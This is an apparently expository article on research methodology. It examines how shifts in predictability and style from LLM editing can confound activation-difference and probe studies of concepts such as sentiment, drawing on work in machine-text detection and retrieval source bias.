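# Surprisal and fluency differences as confounds when comparing activations on original and LLM-edited text

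## What is being compared, and how predictability is measured

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to find out which activations carry what information. One popular method compares the activations on two versions of the same text. If the versions differ in a single concept, such as whether a film review is positive, the difference in activations should show how the model represents that concept. Another language model now often writes the second version, and its edit may also change how predictable the text is. The activations may then differ for that reason instead.

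*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the editor to turn negative film reviews from IMDb into positive ones, with instructions to leave everything else alone. In a review that called a film "without a doubt the worst movie", GPT-4o only replaced "worst" with "best". In another, it reworked most of a long sentence, so that the "biggest disappointment" became the "most delightful surprise". *RATE* gave such pairs to reward models, which score how good a text is, so its results are only indirect evidence about a model's internal numbers. In an interpretability study, researchers would run both versions through the model they want to understand (the studied model), record the internal numbers for each, and subtract one set from the other.

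Researchers were pairing original texts with edited versions before LLMs did the editing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), human workers made small edits to about 2,500 IMDb reviews to flip their sentiment. The whole project involved 713 people. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, which largely explains the switch from human editors to LLMs.

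### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the studied model computes for a given token at a given layer. Layers are the model's successive processing stages. Researchers usually record the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

To get from activations to a concept, the simplest recipe averages the activations on the edited texts, averages those on the originals, and subtracts:

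$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{\text{edited}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{\text{original}})$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation on text $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $d_\ell$ is the mean-difference direction. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes taking the mean difference as the most widely used method for computing such vectors. Researchers score a new text by projecting its activation onto the direction; *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) subtracts the training average first. If every original is negative and every edited version is positive, a high score is supposed to mean "positive".

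Because the reviews come in pairs, $d_\ell$ is also the average of the differences within pairs. Details specific to one film, such as its plot or actors, mostly appear in both versions and cancel. Changes the editor makes consistently remain in the average, including any it wasn't asked to make.

There is some independent reason to expect a direction of this kind for sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several methods arrived at nearly the same direction, and the one it examined came from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, not from rewritten reviews. Paired differences are still used, for example in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which computes a shared sentiment direction from them across different tones and audiences.

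A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The mean-difference direction can serve as a probe without any training, and *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares it with two trained probes, logistic regression and a support vector machine. All three compute a weighted sum and differ only in where the weights come from. Training can put weight on any number that helps separate the groups, so a trained probe can use an unintended difference between them as easily as the intended one.

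A 300-token review yields 300 activations per layer, which a study has to select from or combine. Most studies keep only the activation at the last token, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction*; others average over the text. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 such rules on 17 concepts and three models, using AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, but the gap was larger, from 0.042 to 0.113, on concepts of medium difficulty such as IMDb sentiment. Where researchers read the activations therefore matters somewhat for the probe, and also for measuring predictability.

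### Surprisal and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative log probability that a model gives a token in its context:

$$s_i = -\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token to which the model assigns probability 1 has surprisal zero, and less likely tokens have higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In research on human reading, Hale (2001) and Levy (2008) proposed that the effort of processing a word depends on its surprisal, as Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*.

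Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)$$

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes surprisal and perplexity as "closely related transformations" of one quantity. Fluency refers to how naturally a text reads to people. A text with lower perplexity is more predictable, but not necessarily more fluent.

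Suppose a text has four tokens and an editor replaces the second.

| Token | Probability, original | Surprisal (nats) | Probability, edited | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 (replaced) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Average surprisal | | 1.50 | | 1.15 |
| Perplexity | | 4.47 | | 3.16 |

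A perplexity of 4.47 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. For the edited version, the equivalent number is roughly three. The predictability shift is the change in average surprisal from the original to the edited version, here −0.35 nats.

Some researchers subtract perplexities instead. *DeVisE* (2025), which tests medical language models, subtracts the perplexity of each original patient note from that of its edited version and averages the differences over notes. A drop of 0.35 nats in average surprisal lowers a perplexity of 4.47 by 1.3, to 3.16, but lowers a perplexity of 40 by nearly 12, to about 28. The average perplexity difference therefore depends heavily on texts that were hard to predict to begin with, whereas differences in average surprisal count both drops equally.

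### Whose predictions, in what context, at which tokens

These formulas work with any language model's probabilities, but this comparison requires those of the model being studied, because its activations are being compared. Psycholinguists use a language model as a stand-in for human readers because they cannot measure a person's probabilities directly. Interpretability researchers don't need a stand-in, since the run that produces the activations also produces the probabilities.

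Measuring predictability with a stand-in model can give a materially different result. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) scored the abstracts of papers behind Nature's 10, the journal's yearly list of people who mattered in science. Average perplexity was 18.86 under the small model OLMo-1B and 12.25 under Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-7B gave nearly the same average as Llama-3-8B (12.29), but these values corresponded to the top 17.8% for surprise under Llama and the top 27.1% under DeepSeek. Each model scored only papers published after its own training cutoff, so some of the spread may come from differences between the papers.

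Raw perplexities from different models are hard to compare because perplexity is averaged over tokens, and models split text into tokens differently. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) credits Mielke (2019) with the rule that per-token perplexities cannot be compared across segmentations, but measures with a fixed denominator, such as the number of characters, can. This problem does not arise within a single model, and Kiegeland and colleagues accept tokens as a natural unit when studying the model itself.

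The editor is probably the worst stand-in for the studied model when measuring surprisal. G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) measured the entropy of five chat models on their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Entropy is the average surprisal a model expects from the next token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This evidence is indirect because entropy doesn't measure the surprisal of the actual next token, but it suggests that an editor scoring its own rewrites would make them look more predictable than they are to the studied model.

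A token's surprisal also depends on the text before it. The first token of a review is preceded only by whatever prompt or start marker the researcher supplies. With chat models, the context can also include a template of markers that labels a passage as the user's turn or the assistant's. When G. and Lindsey presented the same answers to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as an assistant turn, as a user turn and with no template, entropy was lowest in the assistant turn. The format made only a modest difference in the base version of the model, before training as an assistant. A researcher who reads activations inside a chat template but computes perplexity on the bare text is therefore taking the two measurements in different contexts.

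The measured change in surprisal also depends on which tokens are measured and whether their surprisals are averaged or summed. In the four-token example, the surprisal of the replaced word falls by 1.39 nats, the average falls by 0.35, and the surprisal of the last token does not change. A study that reads activations at the last token could correctly cite any of these figures. In a 300-token review, the same one-word edit would change the average by less than 0.005 nats, which would be easy to mistake for no change. Summing surprisals, the usual practice in reading research, avoids this dilution but makes the result depend on length, so a shorter rewrite has a lower total even when each of its tokens is as predictable as before.

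The example also leaves out the effect on later tokens. In a real text, the new word becomes part of the context for everything after it. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, measured this effect with pairs of prompts that differ in the placement or choice of a few key tokens. On their tests of grammar and stereotypes, the key tokens explained at most about half of the perplexity shift, after correcting for the number of tokens. On a test of ambiguity, they sometimes explained all of it. In the stereotype test, even the full stops accounted for some of the shift. Most studies read activations at the last token of a text, which is often a full stop.

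A surprisal figure for the whole text can miss what happens at the token where activations are read. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for instance, averages perplexity over a statement and trains its probes on the activation at the final token. That seems a reasonable approximation for one-line statements, but much less clearly so for a long review. Reporting surprisal at the edited words, at the token where activations are read and over the whole text takes almost no extra work.

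### When predictability becomes a confound

A confound, in this setting, is a property that changes together with the concept and also moves the activations. It has to do both. As a rough sketch, suppose that an activation is a sum of a concept part, a predictability part and a remainder:

$$h(x) \approx c(x)\,v_c + s(x)\,v_s + r(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is how positive the review is, $s(x)$ is its surprisal, and $v_c$ and $v_s$ are the directions in which each pushes the activation. Averaging over pairs then gives

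$$d \approx \Delta c\,v_c + \Delta s\,v_s + \Delta r$$

with $\Delta$ for the average change from original to edited. The middle term is the problem. It vanishes if edits leave surprisal unchanged on average, and it vanishes if surprisal has no effect on activations. Otherwise the "sentiment direction" is a blend, and nothing in $d$ itself reveals the proportions.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the first half of this with a constructed example. They scrambled the spelling in some IMDb reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews start with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the spelling without being asked. The reward model's score for one garbled review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, while the score for a cleanly spelled review in the same experiment stayed at −5.2. Anyone who assumed that the edit changed only the opening would conclude that the reward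 model scores reviews lower for starting with a vowel. Spelling is also closely tied to predictability. Haller and colleagues insert typos to make statements less like a model's training text, and they use perplexity to track how far the statements have moved from it.

For the second half, G. and Lindsey grouped Llama-3.1-70B's activations at layer 21 by the surprisal of the incoming token. The group averages formed a curve ordered from low to high surprisal, and pushing activations towards the high end raised the entropy of the model's next prediction. This shows that surprisal does move activations, at least in that model. But the experiment didn't involve edited reviews, and the averages followed a curve rather than a straight line, so the equation above is only a sketch. The size of its middle term in practice depends on how far real edits shift surprisal and how strongly the activations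 respond.

The direction of the shift can't be assumed either. In the review containing "the worst movie", the reviewer had just explained giving it "a 2 instead of a 1". GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so "best" follows a terrible score and is quite possibly more surprising than "worst" was. Some of the shift may also be inseparable from sentiment, if praise is easier or harder to predict than complaint in a given kind of text. Removing all effects of surprisal would then remove some of the sentiment too.

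An editor may also change a text's length, as Reber and colleagues note, or its vocabulary and punctuation. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) found that vocabulary and punctuation both shifted in the same direction under three commercial models.

A high score on held-out examples does not rule any of this out, because if the same editor leaves the same mark on the training and test sets, a probe that has learned only that mark will still pass the test. Probe builders now rely heavily on machine-written text. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) used four language models to write all of its synthetic data, in sets of 600 samples, though it tested the resulting probes on separate evaluation data. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one model and one prompt for every training and test example, and warns that this may make its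 test accuracy misleading.

A more informative comparison is between the probe's performance and what the suspected confound can achieve alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle competing instructions, reports a probe that peaked at 0.97 and compares it with a baseline built on surface features of the input, which reached about 0.80. For the film reviews, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier given only each text's surprisal.

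## How much editing by a language model changes predictability

Text edited by a language model is usually somewhat easier to predict than the original, even when the prompt asks the model to preserve the meaning. Van Nuenen gave three language models 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words and including Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections, with the prompt "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, then scored the originals and the rewrites for predictability.

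| Editor | Mean perplexity, originals | Mean perplexity, rewrites | Approximate shift in average surprisal (nats) | Cohen's d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 17.7 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 20.7 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 21.8 | −0.04 | 0.19 |

The shift in nats is the difference between the logarithms of the two means, which only approximates the average shift across stories. Cohen's d is the average change in perplexity divided by a standard deviation. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so changing only the editor changed the effect from negligible to very large.

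The change in perplexity probably varied a lot between stories. Van Nuenen gives a p-value of 0.001 for Gemini, which is consistent with a d based on the spread of changes within pairs. If those changes roughly followed a bell curve, GPT-5.4 made about 12% of the stories harder to predict, Claude about 33% and Gemini about 42%.

These drops show that the rewrites were closer to the English that GPT-2 had learned to predict. GPT-2 did none of the editing, so the drops can't come from a model scoring its own edits. The size of the shift may differ under another studied model, and for an effect as small as Gemini's, so might the direction. A newer model may assign higher probability to slang and typos than GPT-2 does, which would shrink the shift. It may also have learned to write like an AI assistant, which would enlarge it.

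Other GPT-2 measurements mostly show the same pattern, but are less direct because models generated much of the text from scratch. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 30.2 for machine-written samples and 40.0 for human ones. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), original abstracts averaged 43.03, while four sets of machine-written text averaged between 17.26 and 44.62, so one set was slightly harder to predict than the originals.

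### Why rewriting tends to lower perplexity

LLM-edited text is more predictable partly because a language model samples each token from its own probability distribution, so it mostly picks likely tokens. People, by contrast, regularly choose words to which a model assigns a very low probability.

Many systems strengthen this tendency with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the probability of choosing token $t$ becomes

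$$p_T(t) = \frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $u$. Below 1, this favours tokens that were already likely. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.7, which van Nuenen used, these become about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Measured with the original probabilities, the average surprisal of the chosen token falls from 1.03 to 0.97 nats.

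Temperature is unlikely to be the full explanation. Van Nuenen also rewrote 50 stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, and the pattern of stylistic changes was nearly identical (correlations above 0.96). That check covered style rather than perplexity, though, and the changes could still have differed in size. More fundamentally, the sampling explanation concerns the editor's probabilities, so it accounts for lower surprisal under the studied model only to the extent that the two models agree on which tokens are likely.

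The other part of the explanation is that editors correct mistakes. One writer in van Nuenen's collection had broken up "on what I think is good terms" over a "reoccurring issue". GPT-5.4 corrected the grammar, changed "reoccurring" to "recurring" and split a run-on sentence into several. A single correction can remove a lot of surprisal, because tokenizers often split a misspelled word into several tokens that rarely occur together.

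But some polishing probably makes text less predictable. The same rewrite turned "I can't stop crying" into "I cannot stop crying", which seems less likely in an informal post. Gemini edited an insurance executive's plain remarks about his profession to include a sentence about "navigating the rigorous demands" of it. On average, the three editors raised a standard measure of vocabulary diversity by 53% and made words 8.5% longer.

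Text can have a more varied vocabulary and still have lower perplexity, since an uncommon word may be the expected one in its context. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found a similar combination in its machine-written samples, which were more predictable to GPT-2 than the human ones but compressed less well with gzip, a program that exploits repetition.

The amount of visible rewriting therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much predictability changes. Of the three editors, GPT-5.4 changed van Nuenen's 13 markers of style the least (average effect size 0.60) but lowered perplexity the most, while Gemini changed them the most (1.45) and lowered perplexity the least. Gemini's more elaborate vocabulary may have offset much of the reduction in perplexity from its corrections, but nobody has tested this on these stories, and three editors are too few to establish a pattern.

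The surprisal of elaborate wording also depends on which model is being studied. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) gave six models roughly 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers did. Llama 3 models trained further as assistants also differed strongly from human usage, each in its own way, while the base versions stayed much closer to it. A phrase that is likely under GPT-4o could therefore have high surprisal under a base model. The same rewrite might lower surprisal considerably for an assistant model and barely at all for its base model, although the study measured grammar and vocabulary, not surprisal.

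### Edits that make text less predictable

Many experiments require changing one detail of a text rather than polishing it. The new detail may be false, rare or inconsistent with the surrounding text, so the edit can raise surprisal at the changed words and at later words that no longer fit.

*DeVisE* measures the shift in predictability fairly cleanly. It takes admission notes from 1,000 intensive-care patients and changes one vital sign or demographic attribute at a time, for example a heart rate from 94 to 120. Llama 3 70B helped locate the vital signs, but the replacement values came from predefined clinical ranges and no language model rewrote the notes, so the shift comes only from the changed detail. *DeVisE* computes the shift from the probabilities of the models under test rather than those of a stand-in like GPT-2.

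In the first version of *DeVisE*, from 2025, the edits raised average surprisal by only 0.0008 to 0.0019 nats per token, depending on the model. Over a 1,000-token note, this would total 0.8 to 1.9 nats, the same as making one token two to seven times less likely. The standard deviations, from 0.008 to 0.013, were several times larger than the averages, so many individual edits probably made a note more predictable.

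The average shifts from rewriting in van Nuenen's experiment were about 24 to 130 times as large as the largest of these, and had the opposite sign. The texts and scoring models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that if an editor rewrites a whole note while changing a heart rate, the rewriting could easily affect the average more than the changed heart rate does.

A later version of *DeVisE* groups the changes in perplexity by how much sicker or healthier the edit makes the patient. Larger changes in either direction raised perplexity more. Rarity could explain some of this, since *DeVisE* samples values evenly within each clinical range and the extreme ranges contain numbers that doctors seldom record. But rarity doesn't easily explain why making a patient healthier would raise perplexity. A normal heart rate is common in medical notes, but may be unexpected in a note that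 otherwise describes a gravely ill patient.

*DeVisE* doesn't break these changes down by attribute, so we can't tell from it whether, for example, a new age is more surprising than a new temperature. The changes were generally larger in short templates that listed only the patient's demographics and vital signs. The models may have attended more to each number in these templates, but a single changed number also has more effect on the average of a short text.

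GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, didn't fit the pattern of tiny effects. Its perplexity on full notes rose by an average of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Raising the perplexity of a 1,000-token note from 40 to 42.5 would take about 61 extra nats, far more than one unusual number is likely to contribute. Either the edit disturbed predictions across much of the note or the model's scores were unstable, and *DeVisE* raises the possibility of instability. Perplexity may therefore be unreliable even when it is computed from the studied model's own probabilities.

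### Full rewrites and minimal edits

A full rewrite can change predictability slightly almost everywhere, while a minimal edit tends to raise surprisal sharply in one place. If a model inserts a strange detail and also polishes the surrounding prose, the detail raises surprisal and the polishing lowers it, so the two effects can cancel in the average.

In an invented example, polishing a 300-token text lowers surprisal by 0.05 nats at every token. Inserting an implausible number into the text raises surprisal by 9 nats at the number and by 0.1 nats at each of the next 60 tokens, and has no effect after that.

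| Edit | Shift at the number (nats) | Shift at the last token (nats) | Total shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish the whole text | −0.05 | −0.05 | −15 | −0.05 |
| Insert the number | +9.00 | 0 | +15 | +0.05 |
| Do both | +8.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, average surprisal and perplexity are unchanged, but the number is a very surprising token and the final token is slightly more predictable than before. A probe that reads activations at either position would therefore be reading them at a token whose predictability has changed, and a researcher who checked only those two figures would miss this.

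Unlike the case in the first row, real rewrites add, delete and reorder words. Most tokens in the new version therefore have no exact counterpart in the old one, and a researcher can't simply subtract surprisals position by position. The average shift also doesn't show how the change is spread across tokens. GPT-5.4's shift of −0.25 nats per token would total −75 nats over a 300-token story. That could come from a small drop in surprisal at every token, or from removing 15 mistakes that each added 5 nats and leaving the rest about as predictable as before. Comparing the full distributions of token surprisals would help distinguish these cases, because removing mistakes mainly shortens the upper tail.

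A general change in style could affect activations at nearly every position where a researcher might read them, but a corrected typo in the first sentence may have little influence on activations at the last token, 250 tokens later.

### How much the prompt matters

Van Nuenen's results on style suggest that careful wording of the editing prompt may reduce the shift but not prevent it. When the prompt asked the editor to improve a story, the average effect size was 1.11. Changing the prompt to "Please rewrite the following story" made almost no difference (1.16), while asking the editor to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the effect to 0.76.

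Van Nuenen's perplexity figures cover only the request to improve the story. The style results may not be a reliable guide to how the other prompts affect perplexity, because the editor with the weakest effect on style had the strongest effect on perplexity. The request to preserve the author's voice also cut the increases in word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%, but cut the losses of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10 to 15%. If elaborate wording raises surprisal and tidying lowers it, a prompt that mostly restrains the elaboration could make the drop in perplexity larger. This is speculative, but researchers could easily test it by measuring the perplexity of the existing rewrites.

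The same prompt can also affect models differently. When van Nuenen asked Claude to preserve each author's voice, its rewrites became more alike in style than under the general request. The effect size for this loss of variety rose from 0.36 to 0.65, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 0.22.

Limiting the size of the edit is a more direct approach. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), which studies how well detectors recognise AI-polished writing, gives the editing model a text's word count and tells it to change an exact number of words without altering the meaning. Raising that number step by step and scoring each version with the studied model would show how predictability shifts as the edit gets larger.

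A language model may make large changes even when instructed to change little. Van Nuenen cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in which requests for minimal or grammar-only edits still led to substantial changes in meaning. GPT-4o's edits for *RATE* also varied widely in size under a single prompt. A study that uses pairs of original and edited texts should therefore measure the size of the edit and the shift in predictability for each pair, since the prompt doesn't determine either.

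## The case that activation differences mostly track predictability

A language model is trained to predict text, so its activations should strongly reflect how predictable a text is. When an LLM rewrites a text to change its sentiment, it can change the predictability of nearly every sentence, even though the sentiment may depend on only a few words. If these edits consistently raise or consistently lower predictability, the "sentiment direction" computed from the activation differences could mostly represent predictability.

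### A model with two directions

Suppose that an edit moves activations by 1 unit along a concept direction $v_c$, and by 2 units along a predictability direction $v_s$ at right angles to it. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The measured difference is

$$d = 1\,v_c + 2\,v_s, \qquad \lVert d \rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. Here,

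$$\cos(d, v_c) = \frac{1}{2.24} \approx 0.45, \qquad \cos(d, v_s) = \frac{2}{2.24} \approx 0.89$$

A researcher would label $d$ "sentiment", although it lies much closer to predictability.

More data doesn't help. The random variation between pairs averages out as the dataset grows, so an estimate from 100,000 pairs would be extremely close to $d$, but $d$ itself has a cosine of 0.45 with the concept. The two halves of the dataset would also give nearly the same direction, and a researcher could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the direction is right.

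A trained probe, which can use any difference between the groups, can do worse than the mean difference. In a standard linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis, with independent variation along the two directions), the weight on each direction is proportional to the gap between the groups divided by the variance within them:

$$w_c \propto \frac{\Delta c}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad w_s \propto \frac{\Delta s}{\sigma_s^2}$$

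A direction with a large gap and little variation within each group therefore gets most of the weight. The table below keeps the gaps at 1 and 2 and the spread (standard deviation) along the concept direction at 1, and varies only the spread along the predictability direction. The last column shows the same probe's score on human-written reviews that differ by 1 unit in sentiment but not in predictability, where a pure concept direction would score 0.76.

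| Spread in predictability | Cosine of probe with concept | AUROC, edited vs. original | AUROC, human-written positive vs. negative |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The probe that performs best on edited and original texts is the worst at recognising sentiment in human writing. In the last row, however, training helps because predictability varies so much within each group that the probe relies mainly on the concept. But the mean difference still has a cosine of 0.45.

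It isn't obvious which row is the most realistic. A probe is applied to one text at a time, so the variation in predictability between texts matters, and human-written reviews probably vary a lot. An editor could lower surprisal in almost every pair and still leave the two groups overlapping heavily. That overlap would limit how well a probe could separate the groups by surprisal, but it wouldn't shrink the mean difference, which depends only on the average shift.

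### Human and LLM-written text inside a model

Research on detecting machine-written text has found large differences in activations between human and LLM writing. *RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) ran 1,000 pairs of human-written and LLM-written texts through Llama-3.1-8B, which had written none of them. The activations were similar for roughly the first 20 tokens and then diverged substantially, mostly from layer 11 upwards.

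Their detector resembles the mean-difference recipe. It subtracts the activations on the human text from those on the LLM text in each pair, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction of these differences at each layer. To score a new text, it projects every token's activations onto these directions and averages the results. It classifies the text as machine-written if the score is above a threshold.

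After training on 512 pairs, *RepreGuard* reached an average AUROC of 0.963 on text from the LLM it had trained on and 0.935 on text from other LLMs. Binoculars, a detector based on the perplexities of a pair of models, averaged 0.922 on text from the LLM used to set its threshold. The gap was much larger in some transfer tests, such as training on text from Google's PaLM and testing on text from Anthropic's Claude-instant, where *RepreGuard* scored 0.906 and Binoculars 0.612. The two detectors use different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that activations carry information about a text's source that perplexity doesn't.

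The difference also appears near the end of a text, where most studies read activations. *RepreGuard* worked best using only about the last 10% of tokens. Its results stayed similar as that share grew to about 60%, then dropped sharply.

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) averages activations over all tokens, as some probe studies do. At each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, it finds a direction that separates human-written from machine-written text. A small classifier then combines a text's alignment with each layer's direction. The main version finds the directions with logistic regression, but the paper also tests mean differences and PCA.

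On one benchmark covering scientific abstracts, news, creative writing and reviews, the mean-difference detector had an AUROC between 0.991 and 1.000 when trained and tested on the same kind of text. When the kinds differed, its AUROC averaged 0.863, compared with 0.925 for logistic regression. Its lowest score was 0.719, when it was trained on abstracts and tested on creative writing. The effect of LLM authorship on activations therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of text, which would make it hard to remove by subtracting a single "written by an LLM" direction.

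*RepreGuard* found no usable signal in the same GPT-Neo model (AUROC 0.497) on texts from the same benchmark. Since Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got nearly perfect results from GPT-Neo, the failure must come from how *RepreGuard* extracts or combines the signal. A weak result from one method is therefore poor evidence that a model's activations don't distinguish edited text from original text.

*SV-Detect* also tests edited text, which is closer to the case of the film reviews. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained the detector on 800 pairs whose machine text came from GPT-3.5 Turbo: 500 polished texts, 150 rewrites and 150 texts generated directly. It reached an AUROC of 0.951 on polished text and 0.950 on rewritten text. The directions learned from this one editor also worked on others, though less well. On the first benchmark, they gave an AUROC of 0.994 for text from GPT-3.5, 0.973 for Llama-2,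 0.874 for PaLM-2 and 0.866 for Claude.

If every original is negative and every edited version is positive, a "sentiment" probe could score about 0.95 by detecting the editing, without representing sentiment. This applies mainly to edits that change much of the text, since a small edit such as replacing "worst" with "best" leaves far less for a detector to find.

### Source is not the same as surprisal

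These detectors show that activations differ by source, but not that surprisal causes the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to how models process the "statistical patterns" of the two kinds of text, a phrase that could cover surprisal, vocabulary, sentence structure and much else.

The results in *SV-Detect* are evidence against average surprisal as the main cause. A detector that used only a text's average log-likelihood, which is average surprisal with the sign reversed, had an AUROC of 0.465 on polished text and 0.434 on rewritten text. Values below 0.5 mean the machine versions tended to be slightly less predictable than the human texts, the opposite of what van Nuenen found with GPT-2. Reversing the detector's decisions would raise the scores only to 0.535 and 0.566, well below the 0.95 that Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got from activations.

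The activations might still reflect a pattern of surprisal across individual tokens that the average hides. But Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's likelihood with that of alternatives sampled from a model, did little better, scoring 0.572 and 0.546.

Style explains more of the activation differences. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained a classifier on simple counts of features such as em dashes, formatting and connectives like "moreover". It scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on the benchmark that includes polishing and rewriting. They also identified the tokens that each learned direction would make more likely. In all four models, these included "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" on the machine-written side. Words such as "anyway" and "basically" were common on the human side.

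There is therefore stronger support for the broad worry, that activation differences between original and LLM-edited text can easily reflect the editor more than the concept, than for the narrow worry that they mostly track surprisal. Surprisal may be only a small part of what the editor changes. If so, edited and original texts with identical perplexities could still be easy to tell apart.

### Perplexity and search results

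Research on search engines provides more specific evidence about perplexity. A neural retriever converts a query and a document into vectors, typically by pooling activations, and scores the document's relevance by their dot product. The retriever is therefore a little like a probe whose weights change with every query. Earlier studies found that retrievers built on pretrained language models often rank LLM-rewritten documents above human-written ones with the same content, a problem known as source bias. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that low perplexity causes this bias.

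They first had Llama-2-7B-chat rewrite documents from three datasets at several temperatures, with the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance was below −0.8 in all three datasets, and two other retrievers showed a similar pattern.

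The editor stays the same throughout, so the pattern can't come simply from comparing human with machine writing. Annotators also checked 20 sets for each dataset and temperature, each containing a query, an original and its rewrite. They judged the two texts equally relevant to the query in at least 95% of cases.

But these correlations don't show that perplexity has a large effect. The plots show averages for each temperature, which smooth out the variation between documents. If the correlations were computed from those averages, individual documents could follow the trend much more loosely. Temperature also changes which words the editor picks, and those words could affect relevance scores for reasons other than their probability.

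### The two-stage regression

Wang and colleagues then tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity with two-stage least squares. A document's content affects both its perplexity and its relevance score, so correlating the two across all documents would be misleading. The method avoids this problem by using an "instrument", a variable that changes perplexity and affects the relevance score only through perplexity. They used the document's source as the instrument, with $S = 1$ for an LLM rewrite and $S = 0$ for a human original.

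The first stage predicts perplexity $P$ from source:

$$P = \beta_1 S + \tilde{P}$$

The second predicts the relevance score $\hat{R}$ from the perplexity that the first stage predicted, $\hat{P} = \hat{\beta}_1 S$:

$$\hat{R} = \beta_2 \hat{P} + \tilde{R}$$

The terms $\tilde{P}$ and $\tilde{R}$ contain everything that the predictions miss. A negative $\beta_2$ means that lower perplexity raises the relevance score.

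Wang and colleagues estimated $\beta_2$ for six retrievers on each of the three datasets. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and significant at the 5% level: five on DL19 (general search), four on TREC-COVID (biomedical research), and only one on SCIDOCS (scientific papers). Two estimates were positive, but neither was significant. The effect appears in many settings but not reliably, and Wang and colleagues describe it as relatively weak.

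The main objection is that source may not be a valid instrument. The method requires source to affect relevance scores only through perplexity, an assumption Wang and colleagues state explicitly, but an editor also changes style. If a retriever gives higher scores to formal vocabulary or tidy structure, source also affects the score through style, and the estimate no longer isolates the effect of perplexity.

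This is a serious problem because, with a single instrument that takes two values, the procedure reduces to a ratio:

$$\hat{\beta}_2 = \frac{\text{average score of rewrites} - \text{average score of originals}}{\text{average perplexity of rewrites} - \text{average perplexity of originals}}$$

The numerator includes the whole score increase from rewriting, whatever its cause. For ANCE on DL19, rewriting at temperature 0 lowered perplexity by 0.44 on the study's scale, and the estimated effect was −0.44 per unit, which implies that rewrites scored about 0.19 higher. The regression would still give −0.44 if half of that increase came from style, which would make the true effect of perplexity −0.22, or if perplexity had no effect.

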